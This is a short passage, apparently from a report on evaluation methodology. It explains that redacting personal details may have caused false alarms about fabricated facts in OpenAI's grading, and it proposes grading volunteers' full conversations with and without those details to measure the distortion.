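Software also removed identifying details before the analysis, and OpenAI had suspected in April that this step caused false alarms about fabricated facts. To measure this effect, graders could mark the same answers with and without the personal details, using complete conversations shared by a small group of volunteers. The difference between the two rates would show how much the removal distorts the comparison.
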